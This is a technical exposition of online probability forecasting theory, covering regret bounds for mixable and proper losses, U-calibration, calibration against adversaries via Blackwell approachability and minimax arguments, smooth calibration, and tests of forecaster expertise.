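In *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) give a full proof of Chris Watkins's theorem that the constants for mixable losses are the best possible for every number of experts. If a loss isn't mixable, no constant works. Squared loss is also called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. His original version sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so with two outcomes it is twice $(p-y)^2$ and the best constant is $\ln N$. Vovk had settled this binary case in 1990, and Vovk and Zhdanov prove that the constant is still $\ln N$ for any finite number of outcomes, such as a win, a draw and a loss in football.

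A forecaster can also skip steps 2 and 3 and announce the weighted average, with a smaller $\eta$. For binary outcomes, the best regret bound that Vovk and Zhdanov report for this simpler method is four times as large, or $2\ln N$ for $(p-y)^2$, and it also doesn't grow with $T$.

### Several losses at once

Logarithmic and squared loss are proper, meaning that a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent minimises expected loss by announcing 0.7. Absolute loss isn't proper, because this forecaster would do best to announce 1.

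Different users of a forecast may care about different losses. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, show that one sequence of forecasts can compete with $N$ experts under $M$ different losses, if every loss is proper and mixable. For each expert and each loss, their forecaster tracks the quantity

$$\exp\left(\eta_m\times\text{regret to expert }i\text{ under loss }m\right).$$

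The average of these $MN$ quantities starts at 1. If the forecaster keeps the average from rising, no single quantity can exceed $MN$, so the regret under loss $m$ is at most $\ln(MN)/\eta_m$.

To keep the average from rising, the forecaster looks for a probability $p$ at which rain and dry weather would change the average by the same amount. That change is at most zero because, for proper mixable losses, the expected change is at most zero if it rains with the announced probability. If no such $p$ exists, announcing 0 or 1 keeps the average from rising. Chernov and Vovk call this defensive forecasting.

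With ten experts, covering squared loss as well as logarithmic loss raises the regret bound from 2.3 to 3.0 for logarithmic loss and from 1.15 to 1.5 for squared loss. The bound is infinite for infinitely many losses, and it doesn't cover losses that aren't mixable.

### The best constant probability

Many users have no experts to consult and would otherwise rely on the long-run frequency of rain. For them, the natural benchmark is the best constant probability in hindsight. Using this benchmark is equivalent to having one expert for each number between 0 and 1, who always forecasts that number.

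For any proper loss, the best constant forecast is the observed share of rainy days, $\beta$. The average loss of a constant forecast equals its expected loss on a day drawn at random from the record. Rain has probability $\beta$ on that day, so forecasting $\beta$ minimizes the expected loss. A forecaster can therefore aim for $\beta$ without knowing which proper loss the user has.

The running average announces the share of rainy days so far, and can start at one half. Under squared loss we can calculate its regret exactly. Adding an outcome $y_t$ to $t-1$ outcomes with average $p_t$ raises the smallest possible total loss by $(1-\tfrac1t)(y_t-p_t)^2$. The running average loses $(y_t-p_t)^2$ in that round, so

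$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{(y_t-p_t)^2}{t}\le\frac14+\ln T.$$

Over 10,000 days, the regret is 0.25 if it never rains and about 2.9 if rainy and dry days alternate. Orabona's bound of $4+4\ln T$ grows at the same logarithmic rate and also covers outcomes between 0 and 1.

Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024), in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, extend this to every proper loss, convex or not, that lies between $-1$ and 1 and changes by at most $G$ times the change in the forecast. For these losses, the running average has regret at most $2+2G\ln T$. As in Hannan's proof, they compare the forecaster with an imaginary one who sees one round ahead, and use the fact that each new round moves the average by an amount of order $1/t$.

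Luo and colleagues also prove that no forecaster can avoid regret of order $\log T$ under squared loss. They solve the game backwards from the last round. By their formulas, the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee over 10,000 days is about 1.8.

Logarithmic loss needs a small correction. After one dry day the running average announces 0, and its loss is infinite if it then rains. A Bayesian mixture over all constant probabilities, with the starting weight spread evenly between 0 and 1, avoids this. After $r$ rainy days out of $t-1$, its forecast is

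$$\frac{r+1}{t+1},$$

as if the record contained one extra rainy day and one extra dry day. If $k$ of the $T$ days turn out to be rainy, its regret is

$$\ln(T+1)+\ln\left[\binom Tk\beta^k(1-\beta)^{T-k}\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability of exactly $k$ rainy days when each day is rainy with probability $\beta$. It is at most 1, so the regret is at most $\ln(T+1)$, or 9.2 for 10,000 days.

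### Decisions that turn on a threshold

Most people use a forecast to choose an action, such as carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that every such decision defines a proper loss. When a person takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right, the result depends only on the forecast and the weather, and an honest probability leads to the best action on average.

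A good Brier score doesn't protect these users. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine 100 days, the first 50 rainy and the rest dry. A forecaster announces 0 or 1 every day and is right on 80 per cent of the days in each half. The total squared loss is 20, lower than the 25 from always announcing one half.

A gambler uses these forecasts to bet either on rain, which wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, or on dry weather, which wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. The gambler should therefore bet on rain whenever its probability is above 10 per cent. Following the forecasts earns 30. A gambler who knew only that half the days would be rainy would always bet on rain and earn 40. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper loss, a forecaster can have low regret under that loss and still have regret proportional to $T$ under another.

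The running average can also fail. If rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, its forecast is exactly one half on odd days and slightly more than one half on even days, which are dry. Someone who acts on a threshold of one half, and tosses a coin when the forecast is exactly one half, is following the majority rule and makes 2,500 more errors in 10,000 days than with a fixed action. Luo and colleagues use this sequence to show that the running average's regret can be a quarter of $T$. Its squared-loss regret over the 10,000 days is only 2.9, because a tiny change in the forecast hardly affects squared loss even when it reverses a decision.

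If a forecaster is deterministic, an opponent who knows the forecast can make the same user wrong every day. To prevent this, a forecaster who serves users with thresholds has to randomise, even though the forecasts are probabilities.

### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error of a sequence of forecasts as its largest regret under any proper loss with values between $-1$ and 1:

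$$\sup_{\ell}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T\ell(p_t,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T\ell(\beta,y_t)\right].$$

If this grows more slowly than $T$, every user with bounded losses does nearly as well, on average, as someone who knew the final share of rainy days and always took the best action for it. Ordinary calibration, covered in the next section, is sufficient for this but not necessary, and it is harder to achieve.

With two outcomes, we need only consider users with a single threshold $v$. They prepare for rain if the forecast is above $v$, lose $v$ if they prepare and it stays dry, and lose $1-v$ if it rains and they haven't prepared. A user with many possible actions switches between them at several thresholds, and their loss is a weighted sum of threshold losses. The U-calibration error is at most four times the largest regret of any threshold user. Kleinberg and colleagues double both losses, so on their scale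 the factor is two.

Their forecaster for binary outcomes, ForecastHedge, draws $p_t$ at random so that

$$P(p_t\le v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\eta(t-1)(v-\bar p_{t-1})}}$$

for every $v$ from 0 up to but not including 1, where $\bar p_{t-1}$ is the share of rainy days so far and $\eta=1/\sqrt T$. A user with threshold $v$ then takes each action with the same probability as if they were running Hedge on their own two actions. This is true for all thresholds at once, and the expected U-calibration error is of order $\sqrt T$.

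For each of $K$ possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues draw a number uniformly between 0 and $\sqrt T$, add that many imaginary occurrences to the record, and announce the resulting frequencies. These frequencies are the best response to the altered record under every proper loss, so the same forecast is the perturbed leader for all users. The uniform noise resembles Hannan's, but its scale stays the same throughout the game. The expected regret under each loss is of order $K\sqrt T$.

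Luo and colleagues replaced the uniform numbers with draws from a geometric distribution, which favours small numbers. This lowers the bound to

$$4\sqrt{KT},$$

and they proved that no forecaster can improve on this order. With two outcomes and 10,000 days, the forecaster adds about 70 imaginary days of each kind on average, and the bound is 566. Losses here span a range of 2, so this corresponds to 283 for losses between 0 and 1. For more than two outcomes, both bounds apply to the expected regret under each loss separately. The best bound on the expected value of the largest regret was still unknown in 2024.

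### Ten thousand dry days

These forecasters protect users with thresholds, but do badly under squared loss when the weather is easy to predict. Suppose it never rains. The best constant is 0, with no loss, and the running average loses only 0.25, all of it on the first day. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, show what ForecastHedge does on this sequence. In each of roughly the first $\sqrt T$ rounds after the first, it announces certain rain with a probability of at least

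$$\frac{1}{1+e^2}\approx0.12,$$

and each such forecast costs 1. Its regret is therefore at least about $0.12\sqrt T$. If we also count the other forecasts above zero, the expected regret is about $0.69\sqrt T$, or 69 over 10,000 days.

The cause is a noise scale chosen for the whole game. With $T=10{,}000$, noise strong enough to protect a record of thousands of days overwhelms a record of 100. If 52 of the first 100 days are rainy, ForecastHedge's next forecast is exactly 0 with probability 0.26 and exactly 1 with probability 0.28. Methods that add imaginary days have a similar problem, because dozens of imaginary rainy days keep the forecast well above zero until the real record outweighs them.

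### One noise for every threshold

The solution that Frongillo and colleagues found for binary outcomes is to start with little noise in the record and let it grow. On day $t$ the forecaster draws two independent Gumbel variables, $W_1$ for rain and $W_0$ for dry, scaled to have variance 1. The forecast is

$$p_t=\bar p_{t-1}+\frac{\sqrt t\,(W_1-W_0)}{2(t-1)},$$

replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is above 1. Measured as a probability, the noise shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. Measured in days, it grows like $\sqrt t$, as Hannan's noise did in 1957. The paper cites Kalai and Vempala for the perturbed leader, but not Hannan.

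To see what a user with threshold $v$ does, let the record contain $c_1$ rainy days and $c_0$ dry ones, so that $\bar p_{t-1}=c_1/(c_1+c_0)$. Before clipping, the forecast is above $v$ when

$$c_1+\tfrac12\sqrt t\,(W_1-W_0)>v(c_1+c_0).$$

Rearranging this gives

$$vc_0-\tfrac12\sqrt t\,W_1<(1-v)c_1-\tfrac12\sqrt t\,W_0.$$

Here $vc_0$ is the user's total loss from always preparing for rain, and $(1-v)c_1$ is the total loss from never preparing. The user therefore prepares exactly when preparing has the smaller total once the noise is included. This is follow the perturbed leader with Gumbel noise, which is the same as Hedge, and the argument works for every $v$ with the same two draws. Clipping never moves a forecast across a threshold between 0 and 1. Each threshold user's regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and so is the regret under every bounded proper loss.

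After 52 rainy days in 100, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A user with a threshold of 0.5 prepares for rain with probability 0.62, while one with a threshold of 0.2 is almost certain to prepare.

Under squared loss, noise with mean zero adds exactly its variance to the expected loss. Clipping can only reduce the loss, because it moves the forecast closer to both possible outcomes. The regret is therefore at most that of the running average plus the total variance,

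$$\sum_{t=2}^T\frac{t}{2(t-1)^2},$$

which grows like $\tfrac12\ln T$ and is 5.7 for 10,000 days.

The table compares three forecasters over 10,000 days, all of whom announce one half on the first day.

| Forecaster | Squared-loss regret if it never rains | Extra errors at threshold ½ if rain and dry alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Running average | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| ForecastHedge | 69 | 12.5 |
| Running average with shrinking Gumbel noise | 2.8 | 32 |

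The new method makes more errors than ForecastHedge on the alternating sequence because it uses less noise in the early rounds. Both numbers are small compared with 2,500.

Chernov and Vovk had come close to this double guarantee in 2010, for a finite set of experts. According to Frongillo and colleagues, the 2010 method could predict one half for squared loss but give a different, randomised prediction for a yes-or-no decision. In U-calibration, all users see the same prediction.

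### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, adding separate noise to each probability can produce numbers that are negative or don't add up to 1. The forecaster could move them to the nearest valid forecast, but it isn't clear that any single correction is safe for all proper losses. Frongillo and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the noise in proportion to each probability. If outcome $i$ has frequency $\bar p_i$ so far, the forecaster gives it probability $\bar p_i(1+S_i)$. The numbers $S_i$ are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $K^{3/4}/\sqrt T$, restricted to points where $\sum_i\bar p_iS_i=0$.

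If a team has won half its matches, drawn 30 per cent and lost 20 per cent, one possible random draw is $(0.01,-0.01,-0.01)$. The forecast probabilities are then 0.505, 0.297 and 0.198, which still add up to 1. An outcome with a small frequency receives little noise, and one that hasn't occurred receives none.

With $K$ outcomes and $T$ rounds, the regret is of order $K^{5/4}\sqrt T$ for every bounded proper loss, ignoring logarithms. For smooth losses, whose slope changes at a limited rate, it is of order $\log T$ when $K$ is fixed. The protection for users with thresholds has become weaker in its dependence on $K$, since the best possible dependence is $\sqrt K$. With ten outcomes, $K^{5/4}$ is 17.8 and $\sqrt K$ is 3.2.

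Frongillo and colleagues show that normally distributed noise would achieve $\sqrt{KT}$ regret if the forecaster could announce invalid probabilities. They leave open whether a single forecaster can achieve the best rate for every proper loss, and nobody has worked out which rate is best for each loss.

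## Calibrated forecasts against an adversary

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, about 80 per cent of the days with an 80 per cent forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. Checking this requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes, without experts for comparison. Like U-calibration, calibration protects users who act when a forecast crosses a threshold.

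Let $n(p)$ be the number of days on which the forecaster announced $p$, and $m(p)$ the number of those days on which it rained. The calibration error over $T$ days is

$$K_T=\sum_p\left|m(p)-p\,n(p)\right|.$$

The table computes it for 20 days.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Rainy days implied by the forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
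| Total | 20 | 8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

The error is 1.8, or 0.09 per day. Too much rain after one forecast doesn't cancel too little after another, so the error is much larger than the overall difference of 0.2 rainy days.

Calibration error is informative only if forecasts repeat. In the earlier six-day example, expert A announced only one probability twice, and A's calibration error of 1.9 equals the total absolute loss. Forecasters who want to be calibrated therefore choose their probabilities from a fixed list, such as the multiples of 10 per cent.

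A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) compares three forecasts for weather that alternates between dry and rainy. The forecasts' errors over 10,000 days are as follows.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 0 on dry days, 1 on rainy days | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 on dry days, 0.9 on rainy days | 1,000 | 100 |

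Squared loss separates them because it also depends on how well the forecasts sort the days. If it rained on a share $a$ of the $n$ days with forecast $p$, the squared loss on those days is

$$n(p-a)^2+n\,a(1-a).$$

The term $n(p-a)^2$ is zero for a calibrated forecast. The term $n\,a(1-a)$ is zero only if all of those days had the same weather.

### Why a predictable forecaster fails

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that a Bayesian forecaster with coherent beliefs must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any set of beliefs could guarantee calibration on every sequence, but didn't rule it out. Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none can. An opponent can work out the forecast $x$ and make it rain with probability $f(x)$, where $f(x)$ never equals $x$. On the days with forecast $x$, the share of rainy days then approaches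 $f(x)$ instead of $x$, so the forecaster isn't calibrated.

In a simpler version of the argument, it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. All days with the same forecast then have the same weather, and each day adds at least one half to the calibration error. Over 10,000 days the error is at least 5,000, whatever the forecasting rule.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on every sequence. The total error grows only like $T^{2/3}$, so the error per day shrinks to zero. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true". Their paper was published seven years after the technical report.

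The opponent must choose the weather before seeing the random draw. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* points out that randomising makes no difference against an opponent who sees each forecast first. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, avoid this problem by letting a deterministic forecaster announce a narrow interval instead of a single number.

### Hart's minimax proof

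Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995, during a lecture by Foster in Jerusalem. Suppose the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may be random. Each day, the forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain given everything that has happened, round it to the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced values, and announce the result.

Rounding moves each forecast by at most $1/(2N)$, which adds at most $T/(2N)$ to the error. The rest of the error is due to chance. On $n$ days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days differs from its expected value by at most $\tfrac12\sqrt n$ on average. The sum of these differences is largest when the forecaster uses all $N$ values equally often, so

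$$E[K_T]\le\frac{T}{2N}+\tfrac12\sqrt{NT}.$$

With $N=T^{1/3}$, both terms equal $\tfrac12T^{2/3}$. For a million days and 100 possible forecasts, the bound is 10,000, or 0.01 per day.

A real forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy. But the game has a fixed number of days, two outcomes and $N$ possible forecasts, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if the forecaster has a good enough reply to each strategy of the opponent, then one randomised strategy is good enough against all of them. Hart notes that this kind of reasoning is usually invalid, as in the example that every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. The reasoning is valid here because the game is finite and the players can randomise.

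The proof shows that a calibrated strategy exists but not how to find one. A theorem of David Blackwell's, which also implies Hannan's result, gives one way to construct such a strategy.

### Blackwell's approachability theorem

Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) considers repeated games in which each round's payoff is a vector. A set of vectors is approachable if the player can make the distance between the average payoff and the set shrink to zero with probability 1, whatever the opponent does.

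In *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, Katz restates Blackwell's theorem for closed convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A closed convex set is approachable if and only if, for every mixture of moves the opponent might use, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set. The reply in this condition may depend on the opponent's mixture, but the player doesn't need to know the mixture when playing.

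In binary prediction, for example, the payoff can be a two-dimensional vector of a player's regret in one round. Its first coordinate is the regret relative to always predicting rain, and its second is the regret relative to always predicting dry weather.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Player says "rain" | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Player says "dry" | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The target set contains the points where neither coordinate is positive. If the player knew the chance of rain, predicting the more likely outcome would give an expected payoff in this set. The set is therefore approachable, although no player can guarantee a payoff in it in a single round.

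To approach the set, the player uses the average payoff so far. Suppose this average is a point $x$ outside the set, and let $y$ be the closest point in the set. The player chooses probabilities that put the expected payoff on the line through $y$ perpendicular to the segment from $x$ to $y$, or on the far side of that line from $x$, whatever the opponent does. This pulls the average towards the set.

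Suppose it has rained on 52 of 100 days and the player has made 54 errors. "Always rain" would have made 48 and "always dry" 52, so the total regrets are 6 and 2. The player now says "rain" with probability $6/(6+2)=0.75$. The expected payoff is $(0.25,-0.75)$ if it rains and $(-0.25,0.75)$ if it doesn't. Both points are on the required line, because $6\times0.25-2\times0.75=0$.

Hannan's player would say "rain" with probability 0.70 after the same 100 days. That probability depends only on the weather record, whereas Blackwell's method also uses the player's errors. If Blackwell's player had made only 50 errors, the regrets would be 2 and −2, and he would say "rain" with certainty.

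With $N$ experts, the payoff has one coordinate for the regret to each expert. Let $R_i^+$ be the total regret to expert $i$, or zero if that regret is negative. The player chooses expert $i$ with probability proportional to $R_i^+$. If $\ell_i$ is expert $i$'s loss in the next round, the player's expected loss $h$ is the average of these losses with weights $R_i^+$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i^+(h-\ell_i)=0.$$

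This means that the sum of the squares of the $R_i^+$ grows by at most $N$ per round on average. After $T$ rounds it is at most $NT$, and the expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{NT}.$$

The player is therefore no-regret, as in Hannan's theorem. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 316. This is about three times Hedge's bound of 107, but the player doesn't need to know $T$ or choose a learning rate.

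Blackwell submitted his approachability paper in September 1954, and it appeared a year before Hannan's. Hannan told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi that he "did not recognize approachability theory as applying" to his problem. He told Blackwell when he had finished his work on games. Blackwell realised only later that approachability gives the same benchmark. He told Hannan and published the result in *Controlled Random Walks*, in the proceedings of the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians. Hannan also heard that Blackwell had credited him with priority at a meeting. This account relies on Hannan's memories from more than fifty years later.

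### A rule for calibrated forecasts

Approachability also leads to a practical rule for calibration, which Dean Foster published in 1999 in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*. The rule needs to randomise only between two forecasts that are very close together, so the randomness hides only the forecast's last digit from the adversary.

One version divides the range from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal bins and always announces the midpoint of a bin. A bin has too much rain if the share of rainy days after its forecast is above the bin's upper limit, and too little if the share is below the lower limit. Each day, the forecaster does the following:

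1. If some bin is unused or has a share within its limits, announce its midpoint.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring bins where the lower one has too much rain and the upper one too little.
3. Choose between their midpoints at random, giving more probability to the bin that is closer to its limits.

The two bins in step 2 always exist because the lowest bin can't have too little rain and the highest can't have too much.

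Suppose the forecaster has announced 0.45 on 100 days, of which 56 were rainy, and 0.55 on another 100, of which 47 were rainy. The two bins share a boundary at 0.5, so the lower bin has 6 rainy days too many and the upper bin has 3 too few. The squares of these two errors add up to $36+9=45$. For the next day, the forecaster announces 0.45 with probability $\tfrac13$ and 0.55 with probability $\tfrac23$. The expected sum then rises to only 45.25, whether or not it rains.

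The sum of squares rises by at most 1 per day on average, so the excesses add up to at most $\sqrt{NT}$ in expectation. The distance from each midpoint to its bin's limits adds at most $T/(2N)$ to the calibration error. With $N=T^{1/3}$, the total expected error is at most $1.5\,T^{2/3}$, or 0.015 per day over a million days. Hart's bound is lower, at 0.01 per day, but this forecaster has an explicit rule that is easy to compute.

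### Internal regret

A stricter kind of regret also leads to calibration. Instead of comparing the player with a single fixed action, internal regret considers changing the action only in some rounds. For actions $i$ and $j$, let

$$S_{ij}=\sum_{t:\,a_t=i}(\ell_{i,t}-\ell_{j,t}),$$

where $a_t$ is the player's action in round $t$. This is what the player would have saved by playing $j$ whenever they played $i$. The internal regret is the largest $S_{ij}$. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for every action, so it is $\sum_i\max_jS_{ij}$.

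A forecaster can have no ordinary regret but positive internal regret. The earlier forecaster, who announced 0.1 on dry days and 0.9 on rainy days, had a total squared loss of 100, which beats the best constant forecast by 2,400. But announcing 0 instead of 0.1 would have reduced the loss by 50, and announcing 1 instead of 0.9 would have reduced it by another 50. The swap regret is therefore 100, all of it due to miscalibration.

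To see the connection in general, treat each possible forecast as an action with squared loss. If it rained on a share $a$ of the $n$ days with forecast $p$, announcing $q$ instead would have saved

$$S_{pq}=n(p-a)^2-n(q-a)^2.$$

If the possible forecasts are $1/N$ apart, some $q$ is within $1/(2N)$ of $a$. For this $q$,

$$n(p-a)^2\le S_{pq}+\frac{n}{4N^2}.$$

When the internal regret per round shrinks to zero, any forecast used on a fixed share of days must therefore end up within about $1/(2N)$ of the observed frequency on those days. A finer list of forecasts narrows this margin.

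Approachability can control internal regret too, with one coordinate for each pair of actions. Let $S_{ij}^+$ be $S_{ij}$, or zero if that is negative. The player chooses probabilities $p_i$ that satisfy

$$p_i\sum_jS_{ij}^+=\sum_jp_jS_{ji}^+\quad\text{for every }i.$$

This condition means that if probability flows from each action towards the actions that would have done better, the flow out of each action equals the flow in. Such probabilities always exist, and they keep the expected payoff on the required dividing line, just as the weights $R_i^+$ do for ordinary regret. *Vector-Valued Zero-Sum Games and Approachability* (2023) cites a tutorial by Vohra that links approachability to Hannan's no-regret property, then to no internal regret, and finally to calibration. The step to no internal regret needs a new strategy, as the alternating example shows.

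### The best possible rate

Fair coin tosses force a calibration error of order $\sqrt T$, and for more than two decades nobody improved on Foster and Vohra's upper bound of order $T^{2/3}$. In 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to $T^{0.528}$. In 2025 Yuval Dagan and colleagues raised it to $T^{0.54389}$ and proved that some forecaster achieves an exponent below $\tfrac23$, without calculating how far below.

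Their proof relied on the minimax theorem, so it didn't provide an efficient algorithm. Zhang (2026) found one in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^{2/3-ε}) Error Bound* by combining their method with a correction based on approachability. Its running time is polynomial, growing like $T^{7/2}\log T$, but 10,000 rounds would still take about $10^{15}$ steps.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^{2/3}* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below $\tfrac23$, about 0.66294. The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constants, the error bound after a million rounds falls from 10,000 to about 9,500, and the new bound would be half the old one only after about $10^{81}$ rounds. The result matters because it shows that $\tfrac23$ isn't a natural limit. The lower bound for a million rounds is about 1,800, also ignoring constants, so the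 true rate is still far from settled.

### The sign-preservation game

These improvements come from more careful rounding. In Hart's proof, the forecaster knows the chance of rain and rounds it to the nearest allowed value, but rounding errors can cancel across days. If the chance of rain is 0.437 and the forecaster announces 0.43, the expected number of rainy days exceeds the number forecast by 0.007. If the chance is 0.42 on a later day, announcing 0.43 again more than removes this excess. A shortfall from rounding up can likewise shrink when the chance of rain later rises above the announced value.

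Qiao and Valiant turned this into a game on a row of $n$ cells, each standing for a small range of probabilities. A plus sign marks an excess from rounding down, and a minus sign marks a shortfall from rounding up. In each round:

1. The pointer, who plays the adversary's part, chooses an empty cell.
2. The labeler, who plays the forecaster's part, may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to the right.
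3. The labeler puts a plus or a minus in the chosen cell.

The pointer wants many signs to survive, and the labeler wants few. If the labeler always writes a plus, the pointer can preserve every sign by going through the row from left to right. If the labeler varies the signs, the pointer can start in the middle and move right after a plus and left after a minus, halving the remaining range each time. On seven cells, this strategy always preserves three signs.

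Qiao and Valiant used better strategies for the pointer to prove their lower bound. To get an upper bound, Dagan and colleagues changed the rules so that the pointer can reuse erased cells. They showed that if the labeler can limit the survivors to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ after $n$ rounds, some forecaster has a calibration error of order

$$T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}.$$

Dai and Fishelson showed that the amount subtracted from $\tfrac23$ can be improved to $\varepsilon/(9+6\varepsilon)$, and found a labeling strategy with $\varepsilon\approx0.034$. The strategy splits the row in half and starts a separate copy of itself on each half. After a request in one half, the labeler can erase all signs of one type in the other half. Once both halves have had enough requests, the labeler treats the row as a whole for a while and allows more signs of the type just erased, in exchange for a tighter limit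 on the other type.

### Smooth calibration

Tiny changes to the forecasts can cause a large change in ordinary calibration error. If half of 10,000 days are rainy and the forecast is always 0.5, the error is zero. If each forecast is shifted by a different tiny amount, no forecast repeats, so the error rises to about 5,000.

Smooth calibration error avoids this by treating nearby forecasts almost alike. It is

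$$\sup_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t)(y_t-p_t),$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions with values between −1 and 1 that never change by more than the forecast does. In the example, $f$ is almost the same for all the forecasts, so the errors on rainy and dry days still nearly cancel.

With this measure, a forecaster does not have to randomise. Suppose again that it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half, and the forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51. Over 10,000 days the ordinary calibration error is 5,100, but the smooth error is only 51, because $f$ can differ by at most 0.02 between the two forecasts. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues published a deterministic method that keeps the total distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecasts below $2\sqrt T+1$ on every sequence. The smooth error is at most twice this distance.

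Nobody knew until November 2026 whether an error of order $\sqrt T$ was unavoidable. Qiao and Zheng showed in 2024 that fair coins do not force an error that large, even though the number of heads in $T$ tosses typically differs from $T/2$ by about $\sqrt T$, because a forecaster can compensate for past errors. For example, announcing 0.51 whenever there have been more heads than the forecasts implied, and 0.49 otherwise, pulls the accumulated difference back towards zero. Each forecast is off by 0.01, but this adds only about $0.01^2$ to the smooth error per toss. Over a million tosses, the total smooth error is roughly 110, compared with 400 for always announcing 0.5. Qiao and Zheng also found a more refined method whose error against fair coins grows only like a power of $\log T$. Their best lower bound, which used a different opponent, was of order $T^{1/3}$.

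Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved that $\sqrt T$ is the exact order, using some proof ideas from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their opponent makes compensation expensive. Let $S$ be the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. The opponent sets the chance of rain to

$$\tfrac12+\frac{3S}{4\sqrt T}.$$

If $T=10{,}000$ and $S=20$, the chance of rain is 0.65. To bring $S$ down by 0.01 on average, the forecaster has to announce 0.66. The function $f(p)=\tfrac12-p$ then adds 0.0016 to the smooth error on average, 16 times as much as the same adjustment would add against a fair coin.

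If the forecaster doesn't compensate, $S$ tends to drift away from zero. Once it reaches $\sqrt T/3$ in either direction, the opponent repeats the same weather every day, which keeps $S$ from returning towards zero. Whether or not the forecaster compensates, the expected smooth error is at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt T$. An opponent who knows the forecasting rule but must fix the weather in advance can force an error of the same order by simulating the game against the forecaster's average forecasts. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. For 10,000 days, the lower bound is about 6, while the deterministic method only guarantees an error of at most about 400.

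### Passing tests without knowledge

If anyone can be calibrated, calibration can't show that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. A stricter test also checks calibration on selected days, such as even-numbered days or days after rain. Foster and Vohra describe weather that repeats two dry days and two rainy days. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but it fails on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a forecaster can eventually satisfy any countable list of such checks, including the list of every check a computer could carry out.

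Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a more general result. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days and passes anyone who announces the true probabilities with at least 95 per cent probability, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with at least 95 per cent probability, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

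A one-day test shows why a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass. If the true chance of rain is 0.5, an honest forecaster announces 0.5, and a test that failed this forecast on either outcome would fail her half the time. The test must therefore pass a forecast of 0.5 whether or not it rains, so anyone can pass by announcing 0.5. For longer tests, Sandroni uses a minimax argument like Hart's. If the forecaster knew the opponent's random strategy, she could pass by announcing its probabilities, so by the minimax theorem some randomised strategy passes against every opponent. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, since the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

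Foster and Vohra's survey describes several ways around the theorem. Some tests can fail a forecaster after finitely many days but never finally pass one. Olszewski and Sandroni found such a test that an uninformed forecaster can't pass, but it may take an extremely long time to expose that forecaster. It also requires knowing what the forecaster would have announced if the weather had been different. Shmaya extended the impossibility result to infinitely long tests that use only the actual forecasts and outcomes and satisfy a mild mathematical condition.

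Fortnow and Vohra used computational difficulty instead. In their test, the sequence of weather outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors, and a forecaster fails if a correct list of factors occurs after they gave it a low probability. To pass, an uninformed forecaster would have to factor large numbers, and no efficient way to do that on ordinary computers is known. An uninformed forecaster can still pass ordinary calibration tests, because the rule with bins is easy to compute.

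A test can also assume something about how the weather behaves. Al-Najjar and colleagues assume that a forecaster can learn the pattern from data and eventually need no more data. Their test requires the forecaster to name a date by which they will be able to make sharp predictions about long-run frequencies. Under this assumption, an informed forecaster passes and an uninformed one can't. If the assumption is false, the test may reject a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

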